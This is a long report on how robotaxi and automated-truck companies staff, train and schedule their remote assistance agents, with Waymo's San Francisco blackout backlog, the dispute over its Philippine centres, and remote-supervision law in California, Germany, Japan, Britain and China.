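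Requests can also cause more requests. A car waiting in a lane blocks the one behind it, which may then request help getting around it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking each other, and suggested that Waymo might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if its system treats each request as a separate problem.

Smith offered three possible explanations before Waymo published its own. The power cut might have knocked out the wireless network, the cars might have rejected every suggestion the agents made, or Waymo might have handled the excess requests poorly. Waymo's account supports the third explanation most directly, since it describes a backlog, but it does not establish whether poor sorting of the requests added to the delay caused by the shortage of agents.

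The cars' behavior while they waited mattered at least as much. A car that pulls over before asking for help can wait ten minutes and inconvenience only its passenger, but one that stops in an intersection holds up everyone, including ambulances. A fleet that can wait safely therefore needs far fewer spare agents. Smith argues that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 of the SAE scale instead of Level 4.

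### What would help next time?

At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It described changes to its driving software, more training for the staff who answer the emergency hotline, and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

The table compares remedies for the hypothetical blackout, in which 1,000 extra requests arrive at once. Each request takes a minute to handle unless the table gives another time.

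| Remedy | Time to clear the extra requests |
|---|---|
| None: 70 agents, 3,000 cars | 50 min |
| Double the agents to 140 | 11 min |
| Cut the confirmation requests by half | 25 min |
| Cut the confirmation requests by 90% | 5 min |
| Shorten each confirmation to 10 seconds | 8 min |
| Take half the cars off the road beforehand | 11 min |
| Triage alone | 50 min, but the most urgent cars wait only a minute or two |

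More staff would help with almost any emergency, including ones that nobody has anticipated. If an agent cost $30 an hour (also an invented figure), doubling Waymo's 70 agents would add only about 88 cents to each trip. But the extra people would have almost nothing to do on ordinary days, which would make it harder for them to stay alert. Calling in reserves avoids this, as long as they can start work before the streets jam. Zoox can activate extra staff when its agents are busy. Waymo's agents serve every city from one worldwide pool, so it can also draw on people who would otherwise be helping cars far from the blackout.

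Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, cutting confirmations by 90% works better than doubling the staff and costs much less to run.

However, this also removes a check on the car's decisions. If agents sometimes caught a mistake when asked to confirm, a car that no longer requests confirmation may enter the intersection at the wrong moment. Waymo should be able to estimate this risk from its records by counting how often agents disagreed with the car's decision at dark signals. If they almost never did, the check mostly caused delay.

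Pony.ai describes other ways to avoid a surge. In its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said the dispatch system spreads out cars heading the same way so they do not all reach an intersection together, and warns the whole fleet about a blocked road. Lou also said the cars can drive normally without a network connection and ground crews reach a car in trouble within minutes. These are a company's assurances to investors, but spreading cars out is sensible because it deals with the cause of the surge. It would help less in a blackout covering a third of a city, where a car on almost any route would meet dark signals.

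Triage can greatly reduce the harm from a backlog, even though operators answer no more requests. A car in front of a fire station should get help before one on a quiet side street. To rank requests this way, the software needs to know what each car is blocking, which the car itself may not have detected. A firefighter who calls the hotline can supply that information, so the company should give the hotline its own staff and not reassign them when requests from cars pile up.

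Limiting the fleet is the surest way to keep the workload within what the staff can handle. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. In the example where every car's requests double, 70 agents could give the usual quality of service to only 1,500 cars, so the company would have to withdraw half its fleet. It would have to start early, because cars already stuck in gridlock cannot return to the depot and still need help. An automatic limit triggered when waiting times start to rise would probably work better than waiting for a manager to decide the situation is serious.

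For a power cut, reducing unnecessary requests is probably the best first step, because it costs little and works immediately. It would do little after an earthquake that covers the roads with debris, when the cars would need the help. A company needs reserve staff and an automatic limit on its fleet for that kind of emergency. It could test both by replaying the requests from December 20 with today's software and staffing, and measuring how long the last car waits.

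## How are the staff organised, selected and trained?

Waymo has four remote assistance centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. The agents form a single pool that serves every city.

### Waymo's shared pool

Waymo certifies its agents task by task, so new staff can start on easy requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, before they finish learning the rest of the job. Agents cannot change their own certification records.

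It is hard to decide which requests are easy. The question about the school bus in Austin needed only a yes or a no, but to answer it correctly an agent had to look carefully at the bus's signals and know some traffic law. Waymo has not said which certificate an agent needs for such a question. It would make sense to base the requirement on the harm a wrong answer could do, even when the agent only has to choose between two buttons.

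The Event Response Team, which works entirely in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the police. If an American centre closes, the Philippine centres can therefore take over ordinary requests but not the team's work.

If a centre has an outage, Waymo's system automatically reassigns its work to the others, and the company can bring in more agents. It would probably need to, because losing one of four equally staffed centres would reduce the 70 agents on duty to about 52. The invented fleet in the staffing example kept 50 agents busy on average, so with 52 on duty, well over a third of its requests would have to wait.

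Extra staff also have to arrive in time. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that it detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon on the day of the San Francisco blackout, but that requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Those five hours might have been enough to call people in if anyone had predicted the surge.

Outside contractors do much of the work. In the Philippines, Waymo oversees agents through vendor companies. The vendors' supervisors help agents during the shift and, together with Waymo's managers, check the quality of their answers. Partner companies also run local operations in the cities Waymo serves. These operations need mechanics, cleaners, security guards and facilities managers.

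### How the other companies differ

Of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey, only Waymo uses agents outside the United States. Aurora's specialists work in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. Tesla's operators work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, where they back up the Austin service. Both companies employ these workers directly. Zoox has several centres but does not give their locations in its letter.

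May Mobility has one centre, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Motional has one in Las Vegas. A single room is easier to supervise, and Motional keeps its supervisors on site with the agents. But neither company described a backup site for agents if the building had to close. Without one, their vehicles would have to stop safely and wait, or a field crew would have to go out to them.

None of the other companies described anything like Waymo's certificate for each type of request, or a separate senior team for collisions. With a small staff, it may be simpler to train everyone for every task.

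### Getting hired and trained

The companies all check driving records or backgrounds, but their other requirements vary. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which matter when judging a traffic light or a gap on a screen. May Mobility requires experience of remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing or other driving jobs and know the local traffic laws.

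| Company | Entry requirements | Initial training | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driving licence (a Philippine one for agents there), five years' clean record, criminal check, drug test, vision and spatial tests | Lectures, shadowing, simulations, supervised live work, a test for each request type; length not disclosed | Recertification every six months |
| Zoox | Driving licence, driving record and background checks, drug screening, computer and communication skills | Content and length not disclosed | Training when tools or service areas change; recertification interval not disclosed |
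| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record, drug and alcohol screening | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments; length not disclosed | Performance measures; recertification not disclosed |
| Tesla | US licence for at least three years, clean record, criminal check, drug test | Classroom, time behind the wheel, simulated cases, a team lead's approval; length not disclosed | Random audits of help requests; recertification not disclosed |
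| May Mobility | US licence, criminal and driving checks, remote operations experience | Multi-day bootcamp, simulations, then live vehicles on private and public roads; total length not disclosed | Observation and reviews of sessions; recertification not disclosed |
| Motional | Background check, US licence with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Regular training; recertification interval not disclosed |
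| Nuro | US licence, clean driving record | Content and length not disclosed | Performance monitoring; recertification interval not disclosed |

Motional is the only company that gave the length of its whole course, which is 60 days, though it did not say whether that includes weekends. In its early application to test driverless cars in California, Waymo outlined a course that ended with a final assessment in the third week. Trainees started with classroom work and emergency procedures, then did supervised practice, and then practised escalating a problem in a simulation. Waymo's present course may be longer or shorter.

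Waymo's trainees now practise on recordings of real events. This is probably the most useful part of the training, because the instructor knows what happened next and can tell trainees whether their answers would have been right. When an agent makes a mistake, May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the agent individually. It dismisses agents whose mistakes are serious enough or continue after repeated correction.

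Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. This works only if someone finds the mistake. Suppose an agent answers 2,000 requests a month, gets 1% of them wrong, and has 2% of the answers checked at random. The checks would find an average of 0.4 of the agent's 20 mistakes each month, and in about two months out of three they would find none.

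Speed is much easier to measure than correctness, since software can time every answer. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional scores its agents on successful sessions and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. An agent may therefore get constant feedback on speed but very little on mistakes. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a badly paid worker who approves a car's move because a call-centre timer is about to run out. A company could reduce this risk by ignoring handling time unless it is extreme.

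### Shifts, breaks and drug tests

| Company | Shifts | Breaks | Drug and alcohol testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Typically nine hours, such as 5 a.m.–2 p.m. | Agents can log out when tired; schedule not disclosed | At hiring, on suspicion, and at random for 45% of agents every three months |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | Regular breaks and lunch; lengths not disclosed | Drug screening at hiring; later testing not disclosed |
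| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk; lengths not disclosed | At hiring and on suspicion |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes and a 30-minute lunch | Drug test at hiring; later tests at random, on suspicion, after accidents and on return to duty |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes, ending by 6 p.m. | 10 minutes for every 75 worked and a 30-minute lunch | Not disclosed; agents declare that they are sober before each shift |
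| Motional | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Possible when an agent shows signs of impairment |
| Nuro | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Regular drug tests; frequency not disclosed |

May Mobility has the most generous breaks of the companies whose break lengths are published. Five short breaks and lunch divide the day into seven stretches of work averaging about an hour. Tesla's three breaks leave stretches of almost two hours, though operators can ask for more breaks. Mackworth's watchkeepers began to miss more signals after half an hour, but remote agents answer requests instead of watching a dial, so they may be able to work for longer.

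Aurora's 12-hour shifts are harder to defend, especially at night. The company trains its specialists to manage fatigue, gives them a way to report it and take time off, and forbids retaliation against anyone who does. These are good measures, but they depend on tired people recognising that they are tired. Long shifts also mean fewer handovers and more days off. Aurora could check whether these benefits outweigh the fatigue by comparing the mistakes specialists make in the first and last hours of a shift.

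Waymo's example shifts start at 5 a.m., 1 p.m. and 9 p.m. and overlap by an hour, which gives outgoing agents time to hand over. Staff at its Philippine centres could cover the American night without working overnight, because 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Arizona is noon to 9 p.m. in Manila. Waymo says it uses centres abroad to provide service at all hours, but it has not said how it divides the hours between countries.

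Waymo drug-tests a random selection of its agents each quarter. If the draws are independent, an agent has only about a 9% chance of going a year without a test. The tests cannot detect exhaustion, and agents are probably much more likely to come to work short of sleep than drunk. May Mobility's managers assess every agent before the shift, which gives them a chance to notice either problem.

Several companies try to limit distractions for operators. Waymo bans personal devices on its operations floor, while May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks web browsing and video. Such rules have to be enforced, since Uber had a similar one and its operator in Tempe had a phone anyway. Tesla says its software can detect an inattentive operator.

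### What is known about pay

Senator Markey asked the companies 14 questions, none of them about pay, and no company disclosed a wage. Aurora wrote that its specialists are eligible for an annual bonus, shares in the company and benefits. Waymo gave no comparable information about its own agents or its vendors' staff, so the letters do not show how much it saves by hiring in the Philippines.

Less is public about the people who prepare the cars. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker whose job included removing human faeces from back seats. A driverless car has nobody aboard to stop a passenger from making a mess or to clean it up before the next trip. One interview cannot show conditions across the company's depots.

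### From the driver's cab to the control room

Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists. Mines that automate their trucks also have to retrain the drivers they move into control rooms or field jobs.

Former drivers know things that the control room's screens don't show, such as how a loaded truck behaves on a wet ramp and which corners become slippery first. But they are used to handling one truck on one road, so in the control room they have to learn to set priorities, manage radio calls and use the control system's menus.

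Field staff misjudged stopped trucks in both the October 2018 and December 2019 incidents, so workers moving to field jobs need to learn why a truck has stopped and what could make it start again, as well as the steps for restarting it. The move can look easier than it is because they stay in the pit.

A longer course would not necessarily close these gaps. Suppose a communications failure strands a truck once in every 100 shifts on average. A trainee who works 32 shifts beside an experienced operator would have only about a 28% chance of seeing it happen, but could see it in a simulator on the first morning.

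Practising on working machines is risky. When a dozer hit an excavator at Wilpinjong, the worker supervising the dozers was a trainee. May Mobility's training sequence is safer. Trainees start in simulation, then move to a closely supervised vehicle away from public roads before working in traffic.

Mines also need enough staff to cover for operators who are away on training. The control rooms that Chirgwin studied were already short of relief staff, and a mine with that shortage will struggle to send its operators on refresher courses.

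### The dispute over overseas agents

The Philippine centres became a political issue in February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified before a Senate committee. He confirmed that some agents worked there but could not say how many, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026). *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Waymo disclosed about two weeks after the testimony that half of its agents worked there.

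Criticism came from both Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Markey objected on grounds including cybersecurity and employment. He said it was "another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026).

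The safety argument is mainly about licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that people who influence how a car behaves on American roads should have passed an American driving test. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local licence, and traffic rules differ between countries. None of the other six companies has this policy. Motional employs a few agents without a US licence, but only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

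Waymo replies that all its agents hold driving licences and go through the same kind of vetting wherever they work. Agents in the Philippines also need upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale) and learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Waymo adds that agents only advise, and the American team handles the most complex emergencies.

Waymo's point about advice is its weakest, because the agent who said "No" in Austin was only advising. Koopman lists other questions that an agent might have to settle, such as whether an object is a person or whether a car can safely move after hitting someone. A wrong answer to either could be fatal even if the agent never steers the car.

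Training in local rules is a much better reply. Traffic law also differs between American states, so a US licence doesn't prove that an agent knows the rules where the car is. In the Austin case, the agent was in Michigan, answering a question about a bus in Texas. Many people also took their driving test decades ago, while Waymo retests its agents every six months. If those tests cover the right laws thoroughly, they should be better evidence of current knowledge than a licence.

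The Motional exception supports the same conclusion. A driving licence shows that someone knows the rules and is fit to control a car, but a remote assistance agent mostly needs the knowledge. An agent who cannot press a pedal may still be excellent at assessing the traffic at a junction. However, driving teaches people to anticipate what others will do, and experience in one country may transfer imperfectly to another.

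Koopman cares about location for a different reason. He wants remote workers within reach of the law, for example in the same state as the vehicles, and thinks it would be hard to find a worker abroad after a crash or test them for alcohol. His objection would stand even if agents in the Philippines made fewer mistakes than those in Michigan. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he also complains that Waymo avoided telling the Senate whether these agents legally count as drivers.

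### What would show whether licence or location matters?

The Austin mistake came from an American centre, but one mistake cannot show which centres are more accurate. Waymo could publish the error rate for each country, but that would not be enough either. The American agents include the senior team, which gets the hardest work, so they could make more mistakes even if they are better at the job. If Philippine agents handle more requests at night, when the pictures are darker, that could make them look less accurate than they are.

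A fair test would give agents in all four centres the same recorded requests, in random order, and compare their answers with what later footage showed. The recordings should include many cases that depend on American rules, such as those involving school buses or police hand signals. If overseas agents did worse only on those cases, the problem would be their knowledge of the rules. If they did as well as the others on recordings but worse on live requests of the same kind, the connection or working conditions would be more likely causes.

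Waymo could separate the effect of the licence from that of location by randomly choosing half of its Philippine agents to study for and take an American written driving test, then comparing their later answers with those of the other half. It could also compare American agents who are licensed in the state where the car is with those who are not.

The test would have to be fairly large because mistakes are presumably rare. If one group was wrong 1% of the time and the other 1.5%, each group would need to answer about 7,700 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 30 seconds a request, that is about 64 hours per group, or less than two hours per agent with 35 agents in each group. Differences between agents would raise the number of requests needed somewhat, but Waymo could still easily run a test of that size.

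Correa Jullian, Cohen D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe how to derive safety measures for the people who oversee automated heavy trucks, from safety drivers to remote operators. Shared measures would make it harder for companies to argue that their figures are not comparable, as May Mobility did about its rate of requests.

### The industry's best practice

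Waymo and Aurora both say they follow SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), a document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group connected to SAE. The 25-page document separates remote assistance from remote driving, gives examples of what might trigger a request and what data the vehicle could send, and makes suggestions about training.

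The Consortium's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, described one of its examples to AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car would not normally drive. The car sends its sensor data to an assistant, who confirms that the car can follow the markings.

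The document does not treat this work as critical to safety, because the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely and the assistant is not supposed to spot dangers and intervene. Koopman called the practice "both useful and timely" in the same article. Elsewhere he rejects the idea that assistants have no role in safety, arguing that the test is whether their decisions can hurt someone. He is right, because if the assistant in the example misread the markings and sent the car towards a work crew, the assistant would have created a danger even if the car's own sensors prevented a collision.

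SAE Update (2024) reports that every member of the Consortium must agree before it publishes a best practice. This rule may help explain the document's modest demands, since a single company could block a minimum course length or a limit on shifts. The document still has influence abroad, and a United Nations draft, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, refers to it.

On August 25, 2026, SAE International published the Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. It seems to add to the 2023 practice rather than replace it, because it has its own number and SAE's description does not present it as a revision. The companies wrote to Markey about six months before it appeared, so their statements about following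 best practice do not cover it.

### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days watching operations at a centre. They also checked cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the 2023 best practice.

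The audit is useful evidence that the training described in Waymo's letter exists and that staff follow it, but much weaker evidence that agents give correct answers. Waymo's descriptions of the audit mention no measurement of error rates and no comparison between American and Philippine agents. The standard was also undemanding on accuracy, since it treats assistance as not critical to safety, which leaves little reason to set a limit on wrong answers.

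The audit doesn't seem to have tested the pool under heavy load either. A month later, the pool could not keep up during the San Francisco blackout.

TÜV SÜD had gone further in an earlier review of how Waymo works with emergency crews. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), the auditors took part in closed-course tests that checked, among other things, whether the car could recognise officers' instructions. In an equivalent test of remote assistance, auditors would choose several hundred recorded requests, including the one from Austin, and mark the agents' answers themselves.

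## What does the law require, and who is responsible for a mistake?

The Consortium's best practices are voluntary, but several governments now have their own rules for the people who oversee driverless vehicles. These rules differ even on whether those people need a driving licence.

| Place | Who holds the role | Qualifications | Must a person watch all the time? | Limit on vehicles or location | Status in late 2026 |
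|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote assistant or remote driver | Assistant: certification for each type of request, any valid driving licence. Driver: state permit, clean record | No, but the company must monitor each vehicle's status and connection | None yet; remote drivers must be in the US from July 2028 | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Technical qualification, driving licence, training | No | No fixed number of vehicles | In force |
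| Japan | Specified automated operation supervisor | Training; no driving licence | Must monitor the remote viewing equipment | No fixed number of vehicles | In force since April 2023 |
| Britain | Licensed operator, usually a company | Good repute, sound finances, competence | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Main scheme not yet in force |
| China | Remote safety operator | Driving licence, training | The limit on vehicles assumes so | Three vehicles per operator, in designated areas | National trial guidelines |

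### California's two kinds of remote worker

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers, and the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial fleets. The state's Public Utilities Commission has additional rules for robotaxi services, which the new regulations do not change, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

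A remote assistant must have a valid driving licence and be certified by the company for each type of request they answer. The rules do not require the licence to come from a particular country, so Waymo's agents with Philippine licences seem to qualify. The company must keep a list of its assistants' licences and the types of request each assistant may answer. It must also explain to the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have on duty. The DMV does not set the number, but it can examine the company's method, which the public cannot see.

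Remote drivers face much stricter requirements. They need a permit from the DMV, and must have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point and no injury crash that was their fault. A conviction for drunk driving in the previous ten years disqualifies them. Their employer has to describe how it will prevent fatigue.

Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the same limits on working hours as ordinary truck drivers and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. None of this applies to a truck's remote assistants. A company could therefore give its assistants 12-hour shifts like Aurora's, although federal rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving.

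Truck assistants have one duty that robotaxi assistants lack. If police or road crews close a truck's planned route, the assistant or remote driver must follow their directions. Neither may choose another route using only a consumer map app, because such apps do not show which roads are legal for large trucks. The truck may take an alternate route only for safety, not just to deliver on time.

California requires that assistants be able to immobilise a vehicle, or bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. In Koopman's terms, this gives a decider a supervisor's power to stop the vehicle. But the rules do not require anyone to watch the road, so this power may be of little use when a failure goes unreported.

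The company must continuously monitor "the status and functionality of the vehicle" and its communication link, using a redundant network. Software can do most of this. If a car registers no uncertainty as it drives past a loading school bus, its status would probably still appear normal.

The duty to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds is easier to measure. During the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, urged the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. It complained that the amended regulations and the DMV's explanation of them didn't mention such data.

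The state's Vehicle Code also requires the person who answers the telephone line to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", but nobody can understand what a thousand cars are doing at once. The DMV's version is more realistic because it refers to awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". A worker could gain that by opening the car's cameras when the call comes in, though it would still be hard to do well in 30 seconds.

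### The staffing ratio that California dropped

California's legislature came close to limiting the number of robotaxis per remote worker. As it stood in May 2026, Senate Bill 1246 would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five robotaxis. It would also have required assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence.

One person for every five vehicles would have meant 200 people on duty per 1,000 robotaxis in service. At Waymo's worldwide average of about 43 vehicles per agent, the same fleet would need about 23. If it takes four employees to staff each position around the clock, the totals are 800 employees and about 90.

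The service workers' union SEIU sponsored the bill, arguing that the 53-minute hold and the blocked fire engines showed that existing rules were inadequate. It also wanted the new jobs to be in the United States, because the vehicles replace American drivers. The companies' trade association wanted the legislature to wait to see how the 30-second rule worked. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the bill imposed rigid rules where the state had been moving towards performance-based standards.

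In *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a June 22 hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio of supervisors to vehicles. They cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person could best supervise five to seven automated vehicles and could handle brief surges of up to nine. Supervisors with only three tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault. The staff concluded that one person could still safely supervise more than five vehicles, and that a fixed number would become outdated as the vehicles improved.

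The study only weakly supports either side, because it tested people who watched vehicles, while Waymo's agents answer requests. Five vehicles might be too many for a person who has to notice an unreported failure in city traffic, while an agent whose cars rarely need help might be able to handle 43. A sensible legal limit would depend on the job and on how often the vehicles need help.

The staff also advised against requiring a California licence, because only state residents can get one and the US Supreme Court has been sceptical of state residency requirements for jobs. They added that assistants perform none of the dynamic driving task and so need no American licence at all. This was the companies' position, and the staff gave no argument for it.

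### What changes in July 2028

The bill the governor signed on September 30, 2026, does not include the ratio. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the law takes effect on July 1, 2028. Remote drivers must then be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law places no such limit on remote assistants, so Waymo can keep using its Philippine centres.

However, the legislature declared in its findings that people who control vehicles remotely or provide "remote input" must be in the United States, to avoid longer delays, and an assistant's answer is plainly input. But findings explain a law's purpose and do not normally create duties, and this one looks like a leftover from the earlier version.

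The law requires enough staff to "immediately respond" to every call or incident for which someone requests their support, rather than a set ratio. The only exception is a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control, so a power cut that leaves the mobile network working would not excuse a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

No company could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because a few requests will sometimes have to wait however many agents are on duty. The DMV or a court will have to decide how much delay "immediately" allows. A published target, such as answering 99% of requests within ten seconds, would be easier to enforce.

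The law is more specific about field technicians. A company must immediately send a technician when a car becomes stuck and blocks traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. The DMV has until July 2028 to set guidelines for how quickly technicians should arrive. If a shared fault disables many cars, the company must tell the local authorities where the cars are.

Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or give such a warning. The penalty rises to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. These penalties do not cover slow answers to requests from the vehicles themselves.

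Every quarter, companies will also have to report their technicians' response times and how they handle emergency officials' requests, and the DMV will publish summaries. This should partly meet SFMTA's complaint, but it still won't show how often the cars ask for help. The DMV has also ended its reports of "disengagements", cases in which someone switched off the automated driving, because they gave little insight into safety, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

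### Germany, Japan, Britain and China

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas under a technical supervisor. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone fills this role. The detailed rules, as issued in 2022, require the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence and training.

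The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking traffic rules, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor may approve it only if the vehicle's data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

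This rule handles questions like the one in Austin better than anything in California's regulations. An agent who cannot clearly see a bus's lights has a legal reason to refuse to answer, even if a timer is running. German law also requires the vehicle to reject a manoeuvre that would endanger people, but that requirement has the same weakness as the American companies' promises.

Germany's record-keeping rules are unusually useful for investigating remote assistance. The vehicle's keeper must store its position, the times when the supervisor approved manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. An investigator could use these records to tell quickly whether an agent had seen a delayed image.

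A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on German roads since December 2025, as a five-year trial. Germany, like California, therefore treats steering a vehicle remotely and advising it as different jobs.

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services that have a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The company must put a "specified automated operation supervisor" in the vehicle or at a remote site. A remote supervisor must have equipment that lets them see and hear the vehicle's surroundings live at all times. The supervisor must monitor whether this equipment is working and stop the service if it is not.

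In Japan, the supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the law does not expect the supervisor to drive. After a crash, the supervisor must call the emergency services if necessary and send someone to the scene. The company has to train its supervisors for this, and the vehicle records how its automated system was operating. The law does not set a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. In the town of Eiheiji, where the country's first such service began in 2023, one person could oversee three small carts on a fixed path.

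Germany and Japan require different qualifications for similar work. An engineering degree may help a supervisor understand a fault message, but it is poor preparation for judging whether a bus is loading. Japan's approach makes sense for slow carts on a fixed path, but it would be harder to justify for a robotaxi whose supervisor has to interpret traffic signals.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates companies and leaves most details about their workers for later. An "authorised self-driving entity" will be responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, including detecting and dealing with problems. The government planned to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

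An operator that only waits for requests might not count as "detecting problems". Regulations could specify whether software alarms are enough or a person has to watch. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, which might have applied to conduct like Cruise's in 2023.

China's national trial guidelines are the only rules in the table that limit the number of vehicles per person. They also require vehicles to keep at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or a failure of the automated system. Cities add their own rules. Shenzhen's, in force since August 2022, require the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle to compensate the victims when the vehicle is at fault in a crash. The owner can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

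### Gaps in American law

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In its March report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the companies' practices a patchwork and urged policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the fleets grow further. Since then, federal agencies have mainly addressed the subject by investigating individual companies, as in the NTSB's inquiry into the Austin school bus case and NHTSA's query into Waymo's repair. These investigations can expose bad practice, but they don't set minimum standards for training, staffing or delay.

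The gap exists partly because the federal government regulates vehicles, while states license drivers. A remote assistant is not part of the vehicle and, according to the companies, is not a driver either. States that try to fill the gap risk exceeding their authority, because federal law generally overrides conflicting state vehicle standards. The California committee's staff raised this concern about the bill's original requirement for manual override systems.

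In letters to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. Florida also required them to hold a driving licence, while some other states with driverless vehicles did not. The claim about location relied on a 2020 paper, so it may miss newer laws.

Waymo carries passengers in Miami and has a single pool of agents for all its cities. If an agent in the Philippines answers a request from a Miami car, Waymo could be breaking Florida's rule because of the agent's location. Waymo would presumably argue that an agent who only advises is not a remote operator under the law.

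The letters also stated that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober at work. California's new rules narrow this gap for remote drivers of heavy trucks, but not for remote assistants. The drug tests that Waymo and Tesla described to Markey are mostly company policy, which the companies could change. Requiring sobriety by law would cost the companies almost nothing, since they already claim to enforce it.

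### Does an agent who answers a question drive the car?

The companies argue that the automated driving system performs the whole driving task and the agent only supplies information. The J3016 standard and the test that Shi and colleagues proposed support this argument.

Koopman argues that an agent who decides whether a bus is signalling performs part of the driving task. A human driver has to make the same decision, and nobody would excuse the driver's mistake just because it involved no steering.

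California's definitions give some support to both readings. They count detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events as part of the dynamic driving task, and they define a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. On those words alone, the agent who classified the bus in Austin was driving. But the definition of a remote driver also lists braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear, and the definition of a remote assistant covers giving information when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, which describes the Austin request exactly.

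The companies probably have the better reading of the California rules. The DMV changed both definitions to match J3016 after the industry complained, and if every answer about an object counted as driving, remote assistants would have almost nothing left to do. Other tools are harder to classify. If Waymo's 2 mph tool counts as remote driving, the agents who use it in California need a DMV permit.

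SB 1246 adds some uncertainty. Its definition of a remote driver mentions only the "fallback", which is what happens after the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain. A Tesla operator who moves a working car out of a tight space might therefore be driving under the DMV's definition but not under this one. The new definition also formally applies to a different chapter of the Vehicle Code from the rule on where remote drivers can work, so a court may have to decide which definition applies to that rule.

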